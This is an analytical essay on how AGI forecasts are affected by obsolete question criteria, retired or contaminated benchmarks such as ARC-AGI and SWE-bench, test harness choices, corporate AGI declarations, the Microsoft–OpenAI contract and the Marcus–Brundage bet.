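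Many forecasters may never have looked closely at the question's criteria. Metaculus lets users suggest and vote on "key factors" that could change a forecast. In autumn 2025 the top five for this question were a war over Taiwan, more reliable AI agents, delays to power and chips, new contracts for computing capacity, and a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna. None concerned the four tests. Alexander observed in 2023 that forecasts for this question and the harder one had moved more or less together despite the different tests, and took this as a sign that forecasters were responding to AI progress in general. The pattern could equally mean that they were answering both questions with one idea of AGI. Other users of the site think its regulars pay close attention to the gap between a question's criteria and its intent, and Alexander mentions their "immense effort" on the rules. The question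 probably attracts both people who study the criteria and people who don't.

The best explanation for the delay is that AI could already do most of what the question requires, but nobody was completing the tests. One forecaster Alexander quotes raised this point in 2022, and was "more concerned with whether any given AI will do all these tests" than with whether one could.

Suppose AI will be able to pass everything a question requires in three years, and someone will then take about two more years to demonstrate it. The forecast is five years. Three years later, AI is ready and the forecast is two years. Faster progress can no longer shorten the wait, which now depends on when someone does the demonstration. If the chance of that is a constant 29% a year, the median stays two years away, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The published date then moves a year later for every year that passes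 without a demonstration, however good AI becomes.

The median behaved much like this for a while. It was 22 months away in July 2025 and 24 months away in both October 2025 and June 2026. The forecasts also had a long tail. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of a date after May 2030 and a 1.5% chance of one after 2200. Such a tail might come from forecasters who doubted that AI would ever learn to play an old video game, or from forecasters who doubted that anyone would complete the tests.

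There are good reasons why nobody would complete them. The prize competition that might have run the Turing test no longer exists. AI companies gain little from a video game released in 1984, and they train their models not to pose as people. A trader on another page of *AGI When?* sold a position for this reason, arguing that someone has to take the trouble to run the test and that leading models "will be heavily constrained to not appear human". A judge can also ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a refusal on safety grounds will identify the machine however intelligent it is. The trader may have overstated the problem, since a simple instruction to play a character was enough for GPT-4.5 to pass as human. But expert judges would know about refusals and look for them.

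Forecasts for the game alone support this explanation. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows only 30 minutes of learning, one two-hundredth of Anthony's limit. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half before the date for weakly general AI. Only 62 people had forecast it, and its definition of playing the game may be easier to meet than the requirement to explore 24 rooms. Still, if the game had been the only obstacle to the milestone, the two dates should have been much closer. The rest of the gap must come from the requirement for a unified system, the other criteria or the wait for a demonstration.

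The harder question, about general AI, provides another check because it depends less on someone running tests. Its resolution rule, which the Manifold market *When will the first general AI system* copies, lets the question's author and two experts declare the criteria met by majority vote. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the date for general AI moved four months earlier. This fits a shortage of tests better than growing pessimism about AI, which should have delayed both dates.

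This can't be the full explanation. Between December 2024 and October 2025 both dates moved later, and the general AI date moved much further, so forecasters probably became less optimistic about AI for a time. In the second half of 2026 both dates moved much earlier, by over nine months for weakly general AI and by 27 months for general AI. News about AI evidently still affected forecasts for the stuck question, perhaps because a capable agent makes it easier for a hobbyist to run the tests, or because many forecasters were never thinking about the tests.

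An obsolete criterion therefore makes forecast dates later even when there is no AI effect. Anthony's standard has not changed since 2020, but the companies building AI have lost interest in some of the tests. Someone who compares the forecast date with actual progress may conclude that the forecasters underestimated AI, although the forecasters could be right about both AI and the tests.

### A harder question and its replacement

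Question 5121 asks when the first "general" AI system will arrive. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* preserves a copy from February 2026, when the median was April 2033. Again a single system has to meet every criterion:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
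- With suitable robot hardware, it follows written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields.
- It meets a strict standard on a set of programming problems.

People usually call the general AI question stricter than Anthony's, and in most respects it is. Anthony chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do, whereas the tasks in the general AI question need only be possible for "at least some humans". But the general AI question drops Montezuma's Revenge and the limit on SAT exams, so a system could meet its criteria without meeting Anthony's. The rule that a stricter milestone can't come first therefore doesn't apply, although forecasters have always predicted a later date for general AI.

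The robot is probably the main reason. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of several such questions, argues that robotic skill is the limiting item unless the programming set contains too many errors for any system to reach the required score. It adds that the criteria could mislead in either direction. AI might do all purely intellectual work before it can build the car, and many people would then say that AGI had arrived before the question resolved. Or a system might pass every item and still be unable to replace remote workers, because the tasks are short compared with real jobs.

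Matthew Barnett, who wrote question 5121, later considered its definition out of date. His successor question on Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), drops the robot, the exams and the programming, and defines the three adjectives in its title. "Long" means at least two hours of conversation. "Informed" means that the judges and the human participants are all experts on current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that everyone involved is trying to make the machine lose. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, or one participant out of five.

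The pass mark is therefore low, and the difficulty lies in the test conditions. GPT-4.5's 73% against a single human would have easily exceeded it, but that test used five-minute conversations and ordinary judges, so it was neither long nor informed.

Barnett's change looks more like a repair than a redefinition. He left the old question open under its own rules, so forecasts made on it won't be scored against the new test, and he wrote down the new test's requirements before any machine had passed it. He also filled a gap, since forecasters can learn little about who the judges will be from the phrase "well-designed to the estimation of Metaculus Admins". The rules of the *AGI When?* market use much of the same language but are riskier, because they are labelled a draft that "may be updated to better match the spirit of the question". If they change while people are betting, earlier forecasts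 will be judged on a test their makers weren't forecasting.

A test with clear rules for passing, such as the one in Barnett's question, can still be a poor measure of what people care about. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by the group Samotsvety, called the adversarial Turing test an odd choice. The commenter argued that experts might find some trivial way to unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI that passed might change little if it cost too much or the law kept it out of most jobs. The commenter preferred to forecast economic growth or AI's share of the inputs to production.

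The replacement question has a harder conversation test than question 5121 but doesn't require the AI to build a model car. In October 2025, its median forecast was 10 May 2029, about four years earlier than the median for question 5121. Anyone who switched from the old question to the new one as their measure of AGI would have seen the forecast date move about four years earlier without any news about AI.

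### Several questions under one name

Metaculus has several forecasts for AGI, though writers often quote "the Metaculus forecast" as if there were only one. In autumn 2025 they could have chosen October 2027, May 2029 or June 2033. The earliest and latest of these dates are more than five and a half years apart, which is over five times as far as the forecast for the weakly general question moved later between December 2024 and June 2026. A writer who quoted the early date one year and the late one the next could report that forecasters had lost confidence in AI when they hadn't changed their minds.

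Forecasters may also mix up the questions. Another question on the site asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in the second half of 2026 the median answer was 28. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. A year earlier, the same calculation gave July 2030 for superintelligence, while the median for general AI was June 2033. Adding medians gives only a rough date, and just 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But it is strange to expect a superintelligence before a system that can chat for two hours, answer exam questions, write programs and build a model car. Either forecasters think that robots will lag far behind, or they count the months from something other than a passed Atari test.

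Some questions have the same problem because they depend on a definition of AGI from another question. Metaculus asks what share of Americans will have jobs "five years after AGI", and the median forecast is 39.7%. The title doesn't specify which definition of AGI applies. If the five years start when Anthony's milestone is met, a hobbyist getting a chatbot through all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge could determine which year's employment figures count.

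## Benchmarks that were retired or replaced

Anthony's question has been open since 2020, longer than many AI tests stay in use. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Researchers often drop a benchmark soon after machines start to do well on it, which can look like the AI effect. But they have several possible reasons, and often more than one at a time:

- saturation, when top scores are so high that the benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones;
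- leaked answers, when the tasks or their solutions get into the text that companies train models on, so a high score may only reflect memory;
- faulty items, such as a task whose description leaves out something the grader checks for;
- invalidity, when people find that the benchmark never measured the ability it was supposed to measure.

Retiring a benchmark can change what people mean by intelligence only if researchers found that it didn't measure the ability it was meant to test. If they retired it for another reason, they can keep the same idea of the ability and look for a better way to measure it.

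### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for Turing's test, based on an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Its items are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. People work this out from what they know about objects and containers, and Levesque expected a machine to need the same knowledge. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick like always picking the nearest noun scores only 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 95%.

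Levesque argued that the Winograd Schema Challenge would be trivial to grade and hard to game. Ernest Davis wrote most of the test sentences, and he, Levesque and Leora Morgenstern made the full case for the challenge in 2012. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, describes years of slow progress followed by rapid improvement. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a qualifying round. Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% with a language model in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

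Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the Winograd Schema Challenge was easy for people and easy to grade, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. Some of its items were faulty. Simple word associations are enough to solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. For example, people usually talk about repairing roofs and removing fallen trees. Models may also have picked up clues from their large training data. But the main mistake was to assume that a machine would need common sense to interpret these pronouns because people use it to do so.

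This closely resembles the AI effect, but critics had made the same objection before any program did well. In February 2011 Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. In 2012 another researcher asked the authors whether success on the test would be enough to convince them that a program was intelligent. The authors accepted the objection only after programs had beaten the test, but they didn't invent it to explain away the result.

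Kocijan and colleagues also had evidence from outside the test. Language models still gave nonsensical answers to other questions, and in one set of experiments their scores fell significantly once researchers corrected for lax grading and leftover clues. But those experiments covered models trained specifically for the task, not the more general ones that came later. Kocijan's team suggested better tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots now do both every day, so anyone who accepts those tests should reconsider the 2022 verdict.

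The researchers always wanted to test for common sense, and they changed their minds only about whether the challenge did so. This matters for anyone who forecast when AI would have common sense and planned to use the challenge to judge whether the forecast was right.

### ARC-AGI before and after each version fell

ARC-AGI has had three versions, and its makers have had to explain what a high score on each would show. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) claimed that a program that solved the original puzzles at human level could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require "human-level, human-like fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chollet called this claim "highly speculative" and compared it to AI pioneer Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities.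 He also warned that the puzzles might be solvable by shortcuts that don't require intelligence.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within the contest's $10,000 budget, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. But it also wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI", a point it said it had repeated dozens of times that year, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. The foundation proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

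By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation was making a more modest claim about what the first version had shown. According to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles detected when language models first showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", which is far less than human-level fluid intelligence. The foundation also suspects that companies, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models needed less reasoning to solve them. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC-AGI does, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This shows that the model knew the puzzles, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score. Chollet's caution in 2019 allowed for this weaker claim, but anyone who had used the original claim to forecast what a pass would mean would have expected too much.

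The foundation had been working on the second version since 2022, before o3 appeared. It kept the coloured grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The foundation expected it to show what AI still couldn't do and predicted that o3 might score under 30%. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the released o3, a different system from the preview, scored about 3% in April 2025, while ordinary people averaged 60%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the rise in scores as a sign of the improved reasoning that made coding agents useful.

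The third version, launched on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, when he wrote that a better test would let the test-taker interact with a task and would measure how much feedback it needed. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported starting scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for AI. A month later, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented its dataset as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI."

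On 2 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that keeps the model's reasoning between requests. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation celebrated a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It said it had made clear when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

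Those words appear in neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper, but the foundation's staff had said much the same before Astra. In *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, a spring 2026 interview with Push to Talk, the game developer Lukas Donkers said, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." He added that as long as it was unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. The foundation had already taken this position on the benchmark's first version in 2024, so the caveat was not a response to Astra.

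The position is consistent, since a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But if failing it is strong evidence against AGI, passing it has to count for something. Suppose someone gives a new system a 10% chance of being AGI, is sure that AGI would pass, and thinks that a lesser system has a one-in-five chance of passing. After a pass, the 10% should rise to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%.

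That is well short of proof, but it is a big change. A pass would mean little only if lesser systems were almost bound to pass too, and the test's builders didn't expect that. Donkers's personal view was that only a completely new kind of AI would saturate it, and that a big lab couldn't do so with money and computing power. The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won, but Astra used fewer than the median human on 96% of levels.

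The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Few ordinary people could pass a test of either. Such a benchmark would tighten the foundation's 2024 criterion, which covered tasks that ordinary people find easy. It would still fit the foundation's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

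### Two scores for one model

A language model can't play a game without test software, often called a harness, that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can still see on later turns. The foundation's standard software carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The alternative, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores for Astra come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare scores at the same setting:

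| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of software matters more here than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates this, because the adapter gives no hints about the games. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The foundation keeps the standard software to compare all companies' models under the same minimal conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter's score still seems the better guide to what Astra can do.

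At launch, *ARC-AGI-3* said that official scores would not use a harness, because software built for particular games can hide a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one written by Duke University researchers, but the same harness did not help it on another game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 had done badly because the official set-up discarded its reasoning. By September the foundation had changed its rules and was reporting both kinds of score.

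Whether this loosened the test is debatable. The foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, had said in spring that it would accept features that a company offers to all its customers, and the adapter fits that description quite well. But someone who predicted in April that AI would officially pass 90% in 2026 was right if the adapter's score counts and, judging by Astra, wrong if only the standard score does. Forecasts also depend on the scoring rule, which squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves for each level. An AI that beats every level in twice as many moves as people scores 25%, while a forecaster who thought the score was the share of games won would expect 100%.

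### SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had experts check 1,699 problems and kept 500. It released these in 2024 as a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

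Eighteen months later OpenAI dropped the improved version too, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. One hidden test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the problem description.

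The answers had also leaked. When OpenAI used one model to question others about the problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of the original fixes, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, about 6% of the benchmark.

The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the record at the time. This ceiling is rough, since a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test checks for, but a forecast that AI would reach 95% depended partly on how much of the benchmark models would remember.

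OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and others adopted it too. The Center for AI Safety added it to its public dashboard because leading models were close to the ceiling of earlier benchmarks, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, only 70% of the tasks were sound, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken ones. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the cases were unsolvable.

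OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure its models, but its complaints concern particular tests and leaked fixes, which other people can check. It did not argue in either case that fixing software takes no intelligence, or that it had misunderstood what coding ability is.

### Why the gap always looks large

Researchers prefer benchmarks that AI hasn't beaten, because they can't use a saturated one to determine which system is better. So the benchmarks in use at any given time are mostly ones on which AI does badly. Someone who judges progress by them will see a large gap between AI and people however fast AI improves.

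Suppose researchers always use two tests and replace a test once AI scores over 90% on it. Each test from A to D is harder than the one before, and the table shows what the best AI of each year would score on all four, including those not in use that year.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Tests in use | Average, tests in use | Average, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0% | 0% | A and B | 27.5% | 14% |
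| 2 | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% | B and C | 27.5% | 38% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% | C and D | 27.5% | 63% |

AI improves every year, and its average score on all four tests more than quadruples, but its average on the tests in use stays at 27.5%. A reader who follows only the current tests could conclude that AI is no closer to human level, even though nobody has changed the definition of intelligence or made a mistake.

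A model's score on ARC-AGI can depend heavily on the version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with 97.5% on the first version, 92.5% on the second and 7.78% on the third. *ARC-AGI-3* gives its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and describes this gap as "definitionally a moving target". Measuring the gap is a sensible way to find out what AI still can't do, but a poor way to measure how far AI has come.

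The human score also reflects selection, because the foundation included a game only if at least two of ten testers had completed it. "Humans score 100%" therefore means that each game could be completed by some people. A typical person playing all of them would almost certainly score lower.

How quickly models reach high scores on successive benchmarks is more informative than how far they fall short on the newest one. Leading models took about six years to pass 90% on the first version of ARC-AGI, sixteen months on the second and just over five months on the third, using the adapter. These times aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differ and companies now spend far more on AI, but they show an acceleration that can't be seen in the scores on each new version.

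The selection effect could make forecasts too late even if no one redefines intelligence. A survey respondent who thinks of the latest unbeaten benchmark whenever they are asked about HLMI will see a similar gap between AI and the benchmark each time, and may give a similar number of years. The resulting pattern would look much like Platt's law. This is only a guess about how respondents think, but a surveyor could test it by first showing AI's scores on older benchmarks to a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

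### What happens to forecasts that are still open

By the time a benchmark is retired because of saturation, most forecasts about it have already been settled. Forecasts that are still open can be hard to settle if companies stop publishing scores. A question about when AI will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified now depends on somebody continuing to run the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, still reports scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels the benchmark "Flawed". It uses only 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its test software in February 2026, so its score could cross a threshold when a company's own score doesn't, or could rise because of the new software. If nobody runs the best models on the benchmark, the question could remain unresolved, as Anthony's has.

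Leaked answers have the opposite effect, because a model can reach the threshold before it has the ability the forecaster had in mind. If a benchmark is found to be invalid, the date doesn't change but becomes less useful. Anthony's question still includes the Winograd test, although two of the challenge's authors no longer think that passing it shows common sense. Kocijan and colleagues also say that the items in Winogrande, the question's example data set, are often flawed and fall well short of Levesque's rules.

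Replacing a benchmark can also make a milestone harder to reach without changing its name. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that the 2024 ARC Prize offered a $600,000 grand prize for passing 85% on the first version. The best entry scored 53.5%. In 2025 the 85% threshold applied to the second version, and the winning score fell to 24%. A 2024 forecast that a team would win the grand prize the following year would therefore have been judged on a much harder test.

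Because 2026 was the second version's last year in the contest, the organisers guaranteed the grand prize to the best team. This made a forecast that somebody would win the prize almost certain to come true, but left open whether anybody would pass 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

Some benchmarks have rolling test sets, in which the organisers regularly replace old questions with new ones to keep answers from leaking. The difficulty may therefore change even though the benchmark's name stays the same. Suppose the best model scores 70% in January. By June the questions are harder, and the same model would score 55% on them, while a new model scores 68%. The published top score falls by two points, although the new model is 13 points better than the old one on the June questions. A forecast that the top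 score would reach 75% by June would fail, even if the new model could have scored 80% on the January questions. If the new questions were easier, the forecast could succeed without any progress. Running the old model on the new questions would reveal the change in difficulty, but this would affect how the forecast resolves only if the resolution criteria had allowed for it.

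## Bets and public declarations that AGI has arrived

The ARC Prize Foundation celebrated GPT-6 Astra's scores without calling the model AGI. Within days, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. Announcements like these, and public bets about AI, come with names, dates and stakes, so readers can see who changed a definition and what that person stood to gain. But they can't be used to estimate how often forecasters in general change their definitions, because journalists report on the executives who announce AGI, not on those who keep quiet, and people rarely bet in public unless they disagree strongly.

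### Two announcements without a test

At the press briefing for Astra's launch in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he ended with the words quoted in its title. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

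Brockman had been even vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A pollster could check this by asking a random sample of people whether the best current system is AGI, but Brockman cited no poll. In the same interview he praised Turing for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with a test, but he didn't propose one for AGI.

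On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On 26 August, he had told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks.

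AGI can't have arrived both in March and with Astra in September. Huang may have meant that AGI comes gradually, task by task, but then no single date is right. A forecast of AGI by June 2026 would be correct by his March standard but wrong if AGI arrived only with Astra.

Both men's companies profit from the claim, since OpenAI sells access to Astra and Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make it false. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was a very poorly defined term, and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

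Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that the leading companies are now reversing the AI effect by trying to erase the boundary between people and machines. People also loosen the definition of AGI outside product launches. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, and made that case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. He separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate, so they count as AGI if the term requires only generality.

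Agüera y Arcas also complains that the definition has been tightened. He says many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence, or for a machine with a soul or consciousness. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. That standard concerns how a system learns rather than what it can do afterwards. In September 2026, some people were loosening the definition of AGI while others were tightening it.

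### How Astra compares with earlier tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded to Brockman and Huang within a week. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have never agreed on a test. It therefore assesses Astra against the tests they have proposed, including Turing's, the Wozniak coffee test (a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) and Nilsson's employment test (a machine does the jobs that people do for pay).

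This is a fair method, because everyone who proposed those tests did so before seeing Astra, but there are few results to compare. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the comparison has evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed abilities.

The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the OSWorld and AutomationBench scores matter more to its definition than the FrontierMath score. But they don't settle whether the definition has been met, because a score of 41.4% means little until someone measures how well people do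 on the same tasks.

AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other models' achievements. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the two declarations, but a stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Calling the combined abilities of several systems AGI loosens any definition that requires one general system.

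Well before Astra, people were arguing about whether AGI already existed. Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, arguing that people do useful mental work that Opus 4.5 couldn't, such as running a profitable vending machine. One such example doesn't show that Opus 4.5 failed OpenAI's definition, which covers only "most" valuable work. Cotra makes a better argument in a footnote, that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which hurt them on long, open-ended projects. Much valuable work consists of such projects, so this weakness could well have kept Opus 4.5 from meeting the definition.

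Rather than argue over the term AGI, which "practically begs to be watered down", Cotra proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. AI systems would reach it if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. They would have to run power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz and make chips. Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

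This milestone is far more demanding than the definitions of AGI in OpenAI's charter and Ball's argument, but because Cotra gave it a new name, nobody's AGI forecast will be judged against it. It is also hard to test, since no judge can remove all the humans to see what happens. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few jobs in the chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. Two honest judges could differ by years about when that period ended.

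### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

AGI had lost its financial meaning in April, so Brockman could treat it as a spiritual concept in September. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI wrote that the money would "support us building artificial general intelligence", according to Scientific American.

虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, sets out what happened next. Under the agreement of October 2025, a ruling by the expert panel that OpenAI had reached AGI would have had two effects:

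- OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030.

Microsoft's licence to models and products ran until 2032 either way, even for models made after AGI.

Because OpenAI stood to gain from an early ruling that AGI had arrived and Microsoft from a late one, OpenAI had a reason to read the charter's definition of AGI loosely and Microsoft had a reason to read it strictly.

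In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that the definition of AGI and the procedure in their contract had not changed. On 27 April they changed the contract. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. The new terms use fixed dates in place of an event the companies might have disputed, without offering a better definition of AGI.

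They may have had other motives, since OpenAI also gained the freedom to license its models to others. The timing also doesn't prove that the old contract had kept OpenAI quiet. Astra was much stronger than its predecessors, and Brockman might have said the same under the old terms. But under those terms, experts would have checked a formal declaration. Brockman gave a personal opinion in September, which went through no such check, and OpenAI lost nothing by it.

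The new contract also affects forecasters. In late 2025, it was reasonable to predict that the panel would confirm AGI by 2028, and the forecast specified who would judge it. Because payments no longer depend on a ruling, the panel now has little reason to make one, so the forecast could fail however capable AI becomes. The end of the Loebner Prize similarly left a Metaculus question without the contest it depended on.

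### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus replied to Brockman on the day of the announcement. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wanted to see it attempt ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, he wrote, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

Marcus had challenged optimists to bet before. In 2022, he and Wadhwa made Musk a public offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took the other side of the 2024 bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, gives the terms. If AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000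 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges decides the outcome.

At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

Other forecasters were much less confident. In January 2025, 54 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. On related questions about individual tasks, however, the site's forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

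The three hardest tasks call for Pulitzer-calibre writing, Oscar-calibre writing and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. One reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that these verge on superintelligence, since few people could do any of them. Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so AI must do at least one of these three even if it does all seven of the others.

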